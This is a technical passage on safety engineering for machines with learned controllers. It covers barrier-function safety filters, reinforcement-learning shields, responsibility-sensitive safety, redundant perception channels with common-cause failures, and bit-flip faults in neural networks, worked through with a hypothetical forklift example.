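Engineers can leave the learned controller in charge and correct only its dangerous commands, which preserves the benefits that are lost when a backup controller takes over. They define a safety envelope, the set of states or actions the machine must stay within, and put a filter between the model and the motors. The filter passes safe commands unchanged and changes unsafe ones as little as possible. The Bureau of Indian Standards edition of TR 5469 includes such a supervision function among its control measures for AI. As with a backup controller, engineers don't have to prove anything about the network itself.

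The simplest envelope is a fixed limit on each output. For the hypothetical forklift, it might limit speed to 3 m/s and acceleration to between −2.5 and 1 m/s². Such limits are easy to verify and block absurd commands, but they don't depend on where the forklift is. At full speed the forklift needs 1.8 metres to stop, so a speed that is safe in an empty aisle could hit a person 1.5 metres ahead.

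An envelope for a machine with momentum has to take speed and distance into account together. If a forklift starts braking only when it is half a metre from an obstacle, and is moving at 3 m/s at that point, it still hits the obstacle at about 2.5 m/s. This braking rule would work only if the forklift drove no faster than 1.6 m/s everywhere, about half its normal speed.

### Control barrier functions

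A control barrier function, h(x), turns the machine's state x into a single number that is positive inside the safe set, zero on its boundary and negative outside. The safe set is thus every state with h(x) ≥ 0. To keep the machine there, Ames, Xu and colleagues (2016), in *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems*, limit how fast h may fall:

ḣ ≥ −α(h)

Here ḣ is the rate of change of h, and α is an increasing function that is zero when h is zero. In practice α(h) is often γh, where γ is a positive constant, according to *Robust Control Barrier-Value Functions for Safety-Critical Control* (2021). The condition lets h fall quickly far from the boundary, only slowly near it, and not at all when h is zero. Some earlier methods never let h fall, which restricted the machine even when it was far from danger.

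At every control step, the filter solves a small optimisation problem. If u is the command and u₀ is the model's proposal, it must

minimise ‖u − u₀‖² subject to ḣ(x, u) ≥ −γh(x)

For many machines, ḣ depends linearly on the command, so this is a quadratic program, a type of problem that a computer can solve in milliseconds.

Suppose the forklift drives at speed v towards a stationary obstacle at distance d. Its brakes can decelerate it at b = 2.5 m/s², the margin m is 0.3 metres, and there are no delays. Engineers might first try h = d − m. The rate of change of this function is −v, which doesn't contain the acceleration command a, so the filter would have nothing to correct. Subtracting the braking distance solves the problem:

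h = d − m − v²/(2b)

Now ḣ = −v − va/b, and the condition becomes

a ≤ b(γh/v − 1)

The table shows what happens at 3 m/s if the model always proposes to accelerate at 1 m/s².

| Distance to obstacle | h | Command with γ = 1 | Command with γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 m | 5.9 | 1.0 m/s² | 1.0 m/s² |
| 6 m | 3.9 | 0.75 m/s² | 1.0 m/s² |
| 4 m | 1.9 | −0.92 m/s² | 1.0 m/s² |
| 3 m | 0.9 | −1.75 m/s² | −0.25 m/s² |
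| 2.1 m | 0 | −2.5 m/s² | −2.5 m/s² |

The larger γ is, the later the filter intervenes and the harder it then brakes. On the boundary, it requires full braking whatever the value of γ, but never more than the brakes can deliver.

Ames and colleagues show that a barrier can require harder braking than the car's limit allows if it doesn't account for that limit. In their example, a cruise control must keep a gap of at least 1.8 seconds to the car ahead. A car at 22 m/s approaching one at a steady 10 m/s reaches this minimum gap at 39.6 metres. It would then have to brake at 6.7 m/s², but the simulation's comfort limit was about 2.5 m/s². They added the distance the car loses while slowing down to the required gap. For these speeds, their exact formula puts the boundary at 51 metres and a simpler, more cautious one puts it at 69. In simulation, a car with either barrier kept the required gap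 and stayed within the braking limit, but it began braking earlier and took longer to reach its cruising speed.

### Robots driven by large learned policies

Recent work applies these filters to vision-language-action models, large networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot arm movements. One such model, π0.5, learned from demonstrations and does not explicitly represent which space is free.

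*VLPSA* (Wilkinson, Fourney and colleagues, 2026) calculates a barrier for a robot arm from depth-sensor data. The program divides the workspace into small cubes, marks the occupied ones, and solves Poisson's equation to get the barrier, a smooth function that is zero on the surface of every obstacle and positive in the free space between them. The filter applies the barrier condition at several hundred points on the arm and any object it holds, then chooses joint speeds that follow the model's planned path as closely as these conditions allow.

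Wilkinson and colleagues tested the filter in 1,600 simulated runs on SafeLIBERO, a set of tabletop tasks with added obstacles. SafeLIBERO comes from *VLSA* (2025), which also introduced an earlier filter that protects only the gripper. Wilkinson and colleagues reran that filter under their own test conditions.

| Controller | Task completed | No collision | Completed without collision |
|---|---|---|---|
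| π0.5 alone | 49.1% | 23.1% | 18.3% |
| With the *VLSA* filter | 68.1% | 73.0% | 54.4% |
| With the filter of Wilkinson and colleagues | 55.5% | 91.2% | 52.1% |

Both filters prevented collisions, which also raised the completion rate because a collision often ruins the task. But the model completed fewer tasks with the stricter filter than with the looser one. In the group of tasks that varied the target object, completion fell from 49.5 percent without a filter to 39.0 percent with the stricter one. In many of these failures, the model kept reaching for an object that the filter blocked it from touching.

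About one run in 11 still had a collision, although in theory a filter that covers the whole arm and has complete information about the obstacles should prevent all collisions. Wilkinson and colleagues attribute the collisions to obstacles the sensors did not detect, objects that slipped in the gripper, and errors in how the simulator handles contact.

*Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards* (Agarwal, 2026) tests a safety filter for a robot arm near moving hazards. Five ellipsoids represent the gripper, wrist and forearm, and another represents the hazard, which the system tracks by camera. In simulation, the hazard followed six patterns of motion, one of them stationary, with 624 runs each. A run counted as a collision if the robot displaced the hazard by more than a millimetre. The filter reduced collisions from 65.6 to 27.3 percent of runs, while task completion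 fell only from 62.9 to 61.4 percent. On a small physical arm, the robot touched the hazard in 3 of 16 runs with the filter and 11 of 16 without it. It completed the task in 11 runs with the filter and 13 without.

Agarwal also measured how much of the remaining risk came from perception, using the pattern in which the hazard moves 300 millimetres away.

| Information about the hazard | Runs with a collision |
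|---|---|
| No filter | 46.0% |
| Shape and movement estimated from camera data | 22.4% |
| Shape estimated, true movement | 20.2% |
| True shape and true movement | 18.4% |

Perfect information would have removed only 4 of the remaining 22 percentage points, so the other collisions must have different causes. Agarwal lists several simplifications that weaken the guarantee: the filter acts at intervals, approximates how the arm's links move, and leaves the hazard's speed out of the barrier condition. The filter also doesn't guard the elbow or upper arm.

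These are large improvements, but a collision in 9 or 27 percent of runs is very far from meeting any SIL. The benchmarks are deliberately crowded and count light contact with household objects, so the percentages aren't injury rates. Still, the results show that a filter's failure rate has to be measured even when the filter has a proof.

### Shields for reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a controller learns by trial and error from rewards, so it may try dangerous actions while it learns and keep some of them afterwards. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, add a shield, which restricts the controller to safe actions both during and after training. Engineers supply a rule, written in a formal language that can express "never" or "for at least three seconds", and a simplified model of the environment. A program then calculates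 the allowed actions in advance:

1. Mark every state that breaks the rule.
2. Mark every state in which each available action could lead to a marked state, assuming the worst outcome that the model permits.
3. Repeat step 2 until it marks no new states.
4. In each remaining state, allow only the actions that cannot lead to a marked state.

Suppose the forklift drives towards a wall along an aisle divided into cells. At each step, it can keep its speed or change it by one, up to a maximum of three cells per step, and it then moves that many cells. It must never hit the wall. The table gives the new speeds the shield allows.

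| Free cells ahead | Current speed 1 | Current speed 2 | Current speed 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | none | none |
| 1 | 0 or 1 | 1 | none |
| 2 | 0 or 1 | 1 | none |
| 3 to 5 | 0, 1 or 2 | 1 or 2 | 2 |
| 6 or more | 0, 1 or 2 | 1, 2 or 3 | 2 or 3 |

If the forklift is moving at speed 3 with two free cells ahead, it could brake to speed 2 and end the step just short of the wall. But on the next step it would have to move at least one cell and would crash. The program therefore marks the state with two free cells at speed 3 as lost, and the shield never lets the forklift enter it.

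Alshiekh and colleagues apply the method to a water tank that holds 100 litres. A valve lets in up to 2 litres a second and must stay open for at least three seconds once it opens. The shield forbids opening the valve when the level is above 93 litres, because those three seconds could add 6 litres and bring the tank to its limit. In another test, a simulated car learned to drive round a block. Without a shield, it was still crashing at the end of training. With one, it never crashed and learned faster.

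A shield that enforces an absolute rule blocks nearly everything when every useful action carries some small risk. Probabilistic shields instead allow a bad outcome up to a chosen probability. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) compared several types of probabilistic shield on four simulated tasks, two of which involved drones delivering goods among obstacles and other drones. The table gives the results for one of the drone tasks, with a controller that had learned to maximise its reward without regard to safety.

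| Shield | Permitted risk | Measured risk | Actions allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 91.2% | 100% |
| Absolute rule | 0 | 0 | 16.0% |
| Probabilistic | 1% | 0 | 16.0% |
| Probabilistic | 5% | 5.0% | 24.7% |
| Probabilistic | 20% | 19.7% | 73.3% |

The share of allowed actions is only a rough guide to lost performance, since a drone may still deliver its goods after the shield has changed many of its moves. Even so, safety here required heavy restrictions. At a permitted risk of 1 percent, the probabilistic shield was no less restrictive than the absolute one, and it allowed most actions only when the permitted risk was too high for any safety function.

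Some of this loss is unavoidable. Heck and colleagues prove that no probabilistic shield can guarantee the risk limit without restricting some controllers that already meet it. For example, suppose the forklift enters aisle A or aisle B with equal probability, each aisle offers a harmless action and one that always causes an accident, and the permitted risk is one half. A controller that takes the dangerous action in only one of the aisles meets the limit, but one that takes it in both always has an accident. When the forklift is in aisle A, the shield has no information about what the controller would have done in aisle B, so to guarantee the limit it has to block at least one controller that would have met it.

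### Responsibility-sensitive safety

Responsibility-sensitive safety (RSS) is a set of rules for self-driving cars. Each rule pairs a condition on the traffic situation with a "proper response" that the car must carry out when the condition is about to fail. Until then, the learned driving system can choose its actions freely.

For a car following another in the same lane, the condition is a minimum distance. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022) explains the worst case behind it: the car ahead brakes as hard as it can, and the following car accelerates throughout its response time before braking comfortably. The safe distance is

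d = vᵣρ + ½aρ² + (vᵣ + aρ)²/(2b) − v_f²/(2B)

where vᵣ and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, ρ is the response time, a is the rear car's greatest acceleration, b is its comfortable braking and B is the front car's hardest braking. If the result is negative, the safe distance is zero. The first three terms match the forklift's stopping distance, and the last subtracts the distance that the front car covers before it stops.

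With both cars at 20 m/s, a response time of 0.5 seconds, an acceleration of 3 m/s², comfortable braking of 4 m/s² and hard braking of 8 m/s² ahead, the formula gives

d = 10 + 0.375 + 57.8 − 25 ≈ 43 metres

The result depends heavily on the assumed values.

| Changed assumption | Safe distance |
|---|---|
| None | 43 m |
| Rear car brakes at 8 m/s² | 14 m |
| Front car brakes at 10 m/s² | 48 m |
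| Response takes 1 second | 63 m |
| Front car hits something and stops at once | 68 m |
| Rear car can brake at only 2 m/s² | 101 m |

Suppose a learned driving system prefers a gap of 30 metres, or 1.5 seconds. In the worst case it would hit the stopped car at about 10 m/s (37 km/h), whereas with a gap of 43 metres it would stop just in time. If every car is 4.5 metres long, the longer gap cuts a lane's capacity by 28 percent, from about 2,090 cars an hour to about 1,510. These figures are calculated, not measured. The number of crashes the rule prevents depends on how often something like the worst case happens, which the formula doesn't include.

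### What the guarantees assume

All three methods guarantee safety only if their model of the machine is correct. In the aisle example, a forklift at speed 3 with three free cells can stop in time if it brakes at once. If a slippery floor keeps it at speed 3 for one more step, it uses up all three cells and then crashes. The proof by Alshiekh and colleagues doesn't cover this case because it applies only while the environment matches the model. The barrier example has a similar weakness because it ignored delays. Including them would move its boundary from 2.1 metres to 4.9 metres, the same as in the backup example.

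RSS also depends on how other people drive. According to *Efficient statistical validation with edge cases to evaluate Highly Automated Vehicles* (2020), it aims to guarantee that a car doesn't cause an accident, which is weaker than guaranteeing that it is never in one. *Formal Modelling of Safety Architecture for Responsibility-Aware Autonomous Vehicle via Event-B Refinement* (2024) notes that the proof requires every road user to meet certain constraints. For example, if another car moves into the middle of a 43-metre gap, it leaves only about 19 metres, and the car behind is then too close through no fault of its own.

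The problem is greater when two cars meet on a narrow road. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023), a formal verification of RSS, has a separate theorem for this case, in which both drivers share the responsibility for stopping. If both cars are travelling at 10 m/s, with the response time, acceleration and comfortable braking used above, they need about 44 metres between them. If the oncoming driver doesn't brake, the cars collide even though the RSS car did everything correctly.

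Like a backup, the filter can't avoid an obstacle that its sensor misses, and smaller sensor errors can also cause a collision. If a sensor overestimates the distance to the car ahead by 10 percent and reads 43 metres, the following car can hit it at about 20 km/h in the worst case. In one of Agarwal's tests, the model that identifies the hazard named the wrong object in 6 of 624 runs, and the filter protected that object instead.

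Processing speed also matters. In Wilkinson and colleagues' system, a grid of 1-centimetre cubes across the whole workspace took 262 milliseconds to process, during which a hand moving at 1 m/s travels 26 centimetres. They reduced the processing time to 8.5 milliseconds by using fine cubes only around the task and coarse ones elsewhere.

Some researchers train the filter itself, which helps with rules that can't be expressed as geometry but makes the safety function a learned component again. *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026) found that such filters reduced collisions but worked less reliably from camera images than from the true positions of objects. With images, the collision rate stayed high on some tasks.

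Sometimes no command satisfies every safety constraint. A barrier may require more braking than the brakes can provide, or two people may approach the forklift from opposite sides. *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems* (Mousavi, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) derives conditions that rule this out for machines with linear dynamics. Agarwal's filter has no such assurance, and when it finds no solution, it carries out the model's original command. That may be tolerable in a research prototype, but a safety function would have to stop the arm or hand control to a verified backup.

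A filter can also keep a machine safe but stop it from doing its job. If the model commands a forklift to drive straight through a pallet, the smallest correction may leave the forklift standing in front of the pallet indefinitely. *Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters* (2025) analyses such unwanted resting points and the endless loops that a filter can create. Both are harmless to bystanders, but they give operators a reason to switch the filter off.

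### Robust and probabilistic versions

When a model is uncertain, engineers usually plan for the worst case within stated bounds. If they allow for both the slippery floor and the approaching person from the backup example, the forklift's boundary at 3 m/s moves from 2.1 to 7.7 metres, again ignoring delays.

This caution can cancel most of the benefit of a learned controller whose main advantage was driving faster than a simple one. At a blind corner with 4 metres of visibility, the cautious barrier limits the forklift to 1.8 m/s, even when the floor is dry and nobody is there. Engineers can recover some speed by measuring the braking force more accurately or adding a sensor that covers the area round the corner, since both reduce the range of cases they have to allow for.

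*Tunable Real-Time Safety Filters via Set-Based Control Barrier Functions* (Wabersich, Berkel and colleagues, 2025) presents a safety filter for industrial machines. The filter's guarantee holds under any disturbance up to a stated size, and a single parameter sets how strongly it intervenes, as γ does in the forklift example. The paper also provides a learned approximation for computers too slow to solve the optimisation in time, but the formal guarantee applies only to the exact version.

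When engineers don't know the probabilities in a shield's model, they can estimate them from trials. In *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026) calculate a range for each probability and design the shield for the worst values in these ranges. They tested the method on variants of three simulated tasks, using 10 to 20,000 trials of each action in each state. The robust shields kept to the permitted risk throughout. Shields that used the best single estimate of each probability often exceeded it with few trials, although their controllers frequently earned high rewards.

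The robust shields earned lower rewards when data was scarce, and in some cases the ranges were so wide that no shield could meet the limit. Each safety measurement used only 15 runs, repeated with three random seeds, so the proof is stronger evidence than the test results.

The permitted risk also determines how much freedom the controller keeps. In *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a simulated agent crosses a slippery grid with lava, and a risk threshold of 0.01 or 0.001 determines how far from the lava the shield keeps the agent. With either threshold, the shielded agent had only a few accidents during training, while an agent without a shield kept slipping into the lava even after it had learned to reach its goal.

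Showing that a system meets a low risk limit requires far more data than these experiments used. If a single slip of the brakes could cause a collision, the forklift's limit would again require about 600,000 failure-free trials, this time for braking in each state. A tested physical model of the brakes could replace most of those trials by letting engineers apply results from one speed or distance to others.

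## Redundant channels, shared errors and hardware faults

A safety filter or a backup controller can protect people only if a sensor has detected them. When detection depends on a learned model, engineers often add a second channel, a separate chain of sensor, computer and software that does the same task. How much the second channel helps depends mostly on how often both channels fail together.

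### Voting between channels

Suppose each of the forklift's channels misses one person in 1,000 and raises a false alarm in one empty scene in 100. A voter, a simple program or circuit, combines their outputs by a fixed rule. The second and third columns of the table assume that the channels' errors are independent.

| The forklift brakes if | People missed | False alarms | People missed if 5% of misses have a common cause |
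|---|---|---|---|
| Its only channel detects a person | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 | – |
| Either of two channels does | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 50 | 1 in 20,000 |
| Both of two channels do | 1 in 500 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 510 |
| At least two of three channels do | 1 in 333,000 | 1 in 3,400 | 1 in 19,000 |

Braking when either of two channels reports a detection gives the fewest misses but twice the false alarms of a single channel. A two-out-of-three vote gives fewer of both than a single channel, but requires a third channel.

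The last column allows for common-cause failures, in which a single cause such as glare makes all the channels miss at once. If either of two channels can trigger the brakes, the probability of a miss is

0.05 × 10⁻³ + (0.95 × 10⁻³)² ≈ 5 × 10⁻⁵ + 9 × 10⁻⁷ ≈ 5.1 × 10⁻⁵

This is about fifty times worse than one in a million, and almost all of it comes from the common cause. Adding channels doesn't help if the same cause affects them too. The forklift can meet its limit of one miss in 200,000 only if no more than about 0.4 percent of misses have a common cause.

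The six-channel obstacle detector that Gleirscher and colleagues proposed for a freight train is even more sensitive to this assumption. Each channel had an error probability of 4 percent. If 5 percent of those errors were common to all six channels, the detector would miss at least two obstacles in 1,000, about 1,700 times the target rate.

### Splitting an integrity requirement

ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for cars, lets engineers divide a demanding requirement between redundant elements, a step called ASIL decomposition. They may replace one ASIL D requirement with two at ASIL B, or with one at ASIL C and one at ASIL A. They may also keep the full ASIL D requirement on a conventional channel and develop the learned channel under ordinary quality management, so that no safety claim depends on it. Decomposition reduces how rigorously each element must be developed, but it doesn't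 relax the numerical limits on random hardware failures.

All these splits require sufficiently independent elements. Many perception systems combine camera, radar and lidar data into one picture of the surroundings before looking for obstacles. *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach to Safe and Scalable Automated Vehicles* (2020) argues that such a system has overlapping sensors but no independent channels, and recommends two channels that can each operate the car alone.

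Kirchner, Purschke and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Safety-Compliant Transformer Architectures for Automotive Systems*, try to apply decomposition to a single large network. Each sensor has its own encoder, and the encoders feed a shared internal representation. If one sensor fails, the others still supply information, but an error in the shared part affects every sensor's contribution. The implementation they describe also projects the lidar points onto the camera image before the network processes them, so a misaligned camera would corrupt both. Kirchner and colleagues leave verifying independence to future work.

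### Separately written programs

In N-version programming, a method developed for conventional software, several teams separately write their own versions of a program and a voter compares the results. The Airbus A310 used two different programs to control its slats and flaps, and disconnected the system if their outputs differed by more than a set amount.

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether separately written versions of a program fail independently. Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each version had to pass 200 acceptance tests, and Knight and Leveson then ran each one on a million random cases.

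Six of the programs never failed, and the others were right more than 99 percent of the time. But two or more failed together in 1,255 cases, when their individual failure rates would predict only about 127 if the failures were independent. In two cases, eight programs failed at once. About half the faults involved more than one program, and the shared faults appeared in programs from both universities. For example, more than one programmer tested whether three points lie on a line by checking for an angle of 0 degrees and forgot 180 degrees.

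Knight and Leveson concluded that using several versions may still be useful, but that the combination may be less reliable than it would be if the versions failed independently. Supporters of the method attacked the study. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused some of them of misrepresenting it.

Forty years later, *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI coding agents in place of students. The agents produced 48 acceptable programs in three programming languages. Two or more programs failed together in 429 of a million cases, against 115 expected. The most common mistake was to calculate the circle through three points where the task required the smallest circle that contains them. Using different languages did not remove the overlap. Of the 146 pairs of programs in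 different languages in which both had failures, 81 failed on exactly the same inputs.

Voting among three programs still reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131 per million. More than half of the single-program failures came from one program, which two better ones could outvote. The worst groups of three failed 419 times, presumably because two members shared the circle mistake.

### Separately trained networks

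Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help…*, measured the overlap for pairs of small image classifiers. They used the correlation ρ between the two networks' errors, which is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if the networks fail on exactly the same images. If both networks have the error rate p, they fail together with probability

p² + ρp(1 − p)

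For small error rates, a correlation of 0.05 has the same effect as a 5 percent share of common causes. The measured correlations were far higher. The last column of the table follows from the formula and the networks' average accuracy.

| Images | Training data of the pair | Error correlation | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten letters | Same | 0.71 | about 6.5% |
| Handwritten letters | Separate | 0.57 to 0.58 | about 6.5% |
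| Small photographs | Same | 0.73 to 0.74 | about 22% |
| Small photographs | Separate | 0.65 to 0.66 | about 26% |

Adding a layer to one network, or starting its training from differently chosen random weights, barely changed the correlation. Using separate training data lowered it but also made the networks less accurate. As a result, the pairs with separate data failed together as often as the pairs with shared data on letters, and more often on photographs.

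If a correlation of 0.58 also held for the forklift's two channels, both would miss about one person in 1,700, and the second channel would detect only 42 percent of the people the first missed. The correlation may well be different for more accurate networks, since these classifiers were wrong on at least 9 percent of images.

The networks' errors overlapped most on the images where the networks were most confident. In the top eighth of images by confidence, nearly all errors coincided, possibly because some of those images had wrong labels. In the bottom eighth, the correlation was between 0.23 and 0.45. Gottschalk and colleagues also trained networks with an extra penalty for making the same errors. This could reduce the average correlation to zero, but it made the individual networks worse.

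*Examining Redundancy in the Context of Safe Machine Learning* (2020) gives another reason to be cautious about dividing the data. Its experiment trained two identical networks, each on half of the 60,000 training images, and combined their answers. For each of three network types, the combined pair recognised slightly fewer test images (99.50 to 99.57 percent) than one network trained on all 60,000 images (99.51 to 99.61 percent).

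Larger models share errors too. *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues, 2021) compared 52 models and 90 people on sketches, silhouettes and distorted images. Most of the models tended to misclassify the same images, even when their training methods differed substantially, while people made different mistakes from the models. In an earlier comparison, *Beyond accuracy* (2020), convolutional networks shared errors with one another more than people did. A person may therefore be a more independent second channel than another network, as long as the person is paying attention.

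### Combining object detectors

The most recent experiment is closer to a real safety function. In *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection*, Nagao and Machida (2026) applied five differently designed object detectors to 2,000 images from a driving simulator. They measured the average share of objects that every detector got wrong, either by missing a real object or by reporting a false one. No voting rule can correct these shared errors. They also calculated mean average precision, a standard accuracy score, for three voting rules.

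| Detectors | Errors shared by all | Score if any detection counts | Score if half must agree | Score if all must agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19.4% | 0.522 | 0.522 | 0.522 |
| 2 | 9.6% | 0.580 | 0.580 | 0.521 |
| 3 | 6.8% | 0.584 | 0.560 | 0.481 |
| 4 | 5.0% | 0.588 | 0.609 | 0.493 |
| 5 | 4.4% | 0.563 | 0.559 | 0.410 |

If the first two detectors had made independent errors, they would have shared only about 3 to 4 percent, by a rough calculation. Voting also recovered little of the possible benefit. The best combination scored 0.609, and the best single detector, RetinaNet, scored 0.588.

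Nagao and Machida then tested all 21 pairs of seven detectors. Pairs from the YOLO family shared 14.5 to 15.6 percent of errors, while the best pair, FCOS and SSD, shared 7.1 percent. They conclude that different architectures complement each other better than similar ones. This is only a tendency, since the worst pair combined SSD with a YOLO model and shared 15.8 percent. The result differs from that of Gottschalk and colleagues, perhaps because adding a layer is a much smaller change than using a different detector design.

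### Different views and sensors

Nagao and Machida also ran one detector on images from five cameras, mounted up to 60 centimetres on either side of the centre. Shared errors fell from 19.4 to 9.7 percent, but the accuracy score also fell, from 0.522 to 0.387 under the best voting rule. Some objects were displaced or partly hidden in the outer cameras' images, so the detections often didn't match those from the central camera.

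Gottschalk and colleagues imitated different sensors by showing networks three-dimensional digits from up to five directions. This reduced the correlation more efficiently, but it didn't allow as large a saving in test data as independent channels would.

Cameras, radar and lidar differ much more, because they work on different physical principles. Low sun can blind a camera while a radar can still measure distances. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) identifies conditions in which this advantage is lost. A calibration fault can shift the sensors' positions relative to one another while each appears to work normally, and bad weather can combine with a worn sensor to produce errors that look like ordinary clutter. The paper classifies such faults but gives no rate for them. On the forklift, a knock to a bracket that holds both camera and lidar would be a common cause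 of faults in both.

### Diversity scores and proof of independence

Developers often choose channels by a diversity score, such as how often exactly one of two models is wrong. This can mislead them, because

both wrong = average error rate − ½ × (exactly one wrong)

Suppose two models are each wrong on 1 percent of images, and exactly one of them is wrong on 1.6 percent. Both are then wrong on 0.2 percent. If two worse models are each wrong on 5 percent, and exactly one is wrong on 6 percent, both are wrong on 2 percent. The second pair looks almost four times as diverse when diversity is measured by how often exactly one model is wrong, but its models fail together ten times as often.

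*Are Diversity Metrics Measuring Diversity?* (2026) found this problem in groups of three language models. Strict diversity, one of the scores, had correlations of −0.43 to −0.68 with the benefit of voting, so groups that looked more diverse tended to gain less. After controlling for the members' accuracy, the paper reported correlations of 0.01 to 0.32. For another score, focal diversity, the same adjustment moved the correlations from clearly negative to between −0.34 and 0.11.

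A different score did predict shared failures among 38 language models, even after allowing for capability. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) derives the score from a compression-based comparison of the models' outputs. Nobody has shown that it works for camera detectors. Diversity may also shrink as models improve. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites a finding by Goel and colleagues that models' errors correlate more strongly as capability rises.

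Engineers could instead measure joint failures directly, but this removes most of the savings in testing expected from redundancy. If the forklift's two channels were known to be independent, each would be allowed to miss one person in 450, which about 1,650 failure-free demands per channel could demonstrate. Gottschalk and colleagues calculate that proving the correlation is low enough takes about as much data as testing the whole system. For the forklift, that is roughly 540,000 demands, compared with 600,000 for a direct test. Butler and Finelli reached a similar conclusion about conventional programs in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*.

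These experiments contradict the Bureau of Indian Standards edition of TR 5469, which describes independently trained models as unlikely to make errors on the same test cases. That edition also recommends using different teams, labelling rules, training data, hardware and sensors, and suggests using simulation to show that redundant networks have no common-cause failures. Showing this by simulation would require the same large number of demands and a simulator realistic enough to reproduce the shared errors.

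### What a flipped bit does

Redundancy works much better against random hardware failures. A common one is the soft error, in which a high-energy particle strikes a chip and flips a stored bit. According to *V-ABFT* (2026), a paper on detecting such errors, bits flip more easily in chips with smaller transistors.

Many networks store each number in 32 bits: one for the sign, eight for the exponent and 23 for the fraction. The stored value is

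± (1 + fraction) × 2^(exponent − 127)

The table shows what a single flip does to a weight of 0.5, whose stored exponent is 126, or 01111110 in binary.

| Flipped bit | New value |
|---|---|
| Lowest fraction bit | 0.50000006 |
| Highest fraction bit | 0.75 |
| Sign bit | −0.5 |
| Lowest exponent bit | 1 |
| Second-highest exponent bit | 2.7 × 10⁻²⁰ |
| Highest exponent bit | 1.7 × 10³⁸ |

The highest exponent bit matters most because it is 0 in every number smaller than 2, as most weights are. Flipping it to 1 makes the number enormous, and the error can dominate the results of the following layers. A weight of exactly 1 becomes infinite, and one between 1 and 2 becomes "not a number", a marker for an invalid result that spreads through later calculations. *Terminal Brain Damage* (2019) found that flips from 1 to 0 in the exponent do much less harm, because they usually reduce a weight by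 no more than 1.

Lower exponent bits can also be critical. *Evaluating Single Event Upsets in Deep Neural Networks for Semantic Segmentation* (2024) describes a layer in which four of 26 bias values lay between about 0.000015 and 0.00003. Flipping one particular exponent bit multiplied each of these values by 65,536, to between 1 and 2, which noticeably raised the error rate. The same flip did less damage in layers that normally handle larger values. In *Balancing Robustness and Efficiency in Embedded DNNs Through Activation Function Selection* (2025), 28 percent of the parameters in one layer would make a similar jump if a single bit flipped.

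The same errors can occur in an activation, the temporary output of a unit. A flipped bit in an activation normally affects one image, so the forklift may still detect the person in the next, whereas a flipped bit in a weight affects every image until the computer reloads the model.

### Low average vulnerability and critical bits

The Bureau of Indian Standards edition of TR 5469 states that the vulnerability of deep networks to soft errors "is low". This agrees with the experiments if it refers to the average bit flip. Of the 32 bits in a weight, 23 belong to the fraction, where flips cause almost no errors, and only one is the highest exponent bit.

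A low average may still be too high for a safety function. Suppose each megabit of memory has one flip in a million hours. A network with a million weights occupies 32 megabits, so the highest exponent bits of its weights have about 10⁻⁶ flips an hour in total. If all of these flips were dangerous, they alone would use up the limit for SIL 2. The same edition recommends fault injection to find the vulnerable parts, and describes reliable hardware as at least as important for AI as for other software.

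In fault injection, testers deliberately flip bits and observe the output. *Towards a Safety Case for Hardware Fault Tolerance in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2021) tested 500 sets of weight faults on 1,000 images each, and 100,000 sets of activation faults on one image each. Most of these tests flipped only the nine sign and exponent bits. This restriction finds harmful faults faster, but the resulting failure rate applies only to those bits. *TreeFI* (2026) used 65,536 flips for each bit position it examined in one layer, and found that the damage depended strongly on the original value. Testers who sample too few values may therefore miss the dangerous ones.

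### Protection against hardware faults

Engineers can combine several protections, each of which covers different faults:

- **Range limits.** Engineers record the normal range of each layer's activations, and the program cuts off anything outside it. If activations normally stay below 6, an output of 10³⁷ becomes 6 or 0. The program must check separately for "not a number", and it can't detect a wrong value within the normal range.
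- **Bounded activation functions.** These keep every unit's output within fixed limits by design. *Designing DNNs for a trade-off between robustness and processing performance in embedded devices* (2024) found that they lowered the error rate from flips in the highest exponent bit.
- **Error-correcting memory.** Extra bits let the memory locate and reverse a single flip, but it typically can't correct several flips in the same word. It also doesn't protect calculations inside the processor.
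- **Checksums.** Suppose a layer multiplies the inputs 5 and 6 by the weight rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), which gives 17 and 39. The column sums, 4 and 6, give 4 × 5 + 6 × 6 = 56, which must equal 17 + 39. Rounding causes small differences, so *V-ABFT* adapts the alarm threshold to the data.
- **Repeated computation.** The computer runs the calculation again, or two processor cores run it in lockstep and compare results.

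Carmakers can buy processors with several of these protections. *RISC-V Functional Safety for Autonomous Automotive Systems* (Andreasyan, Struve and colleagues, 2026) describes one, certified to ASIL D in 2025, that has lockstep cores and error-correcting memory. The paper also points out that perception failures are not among the random hardware faults that ISO 26262 covers. The certificate is therefore no evidence that a model running on the processor recognises people.

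Duplicating a model has the same limitation, as the table shows.

| Arrangement | Flip during a calculation | Flip in a stored weight | Person the model never recognises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same model run twice from one memory | Detected | Same error twice | Missed twice |
| Same model on two computers with separate memories | Detected | Detected | Missed twice |
| Different models on two computers | Detected if it changes the answer enough | Detected if it changes the answer enough | Detected if the other model recognises the person |

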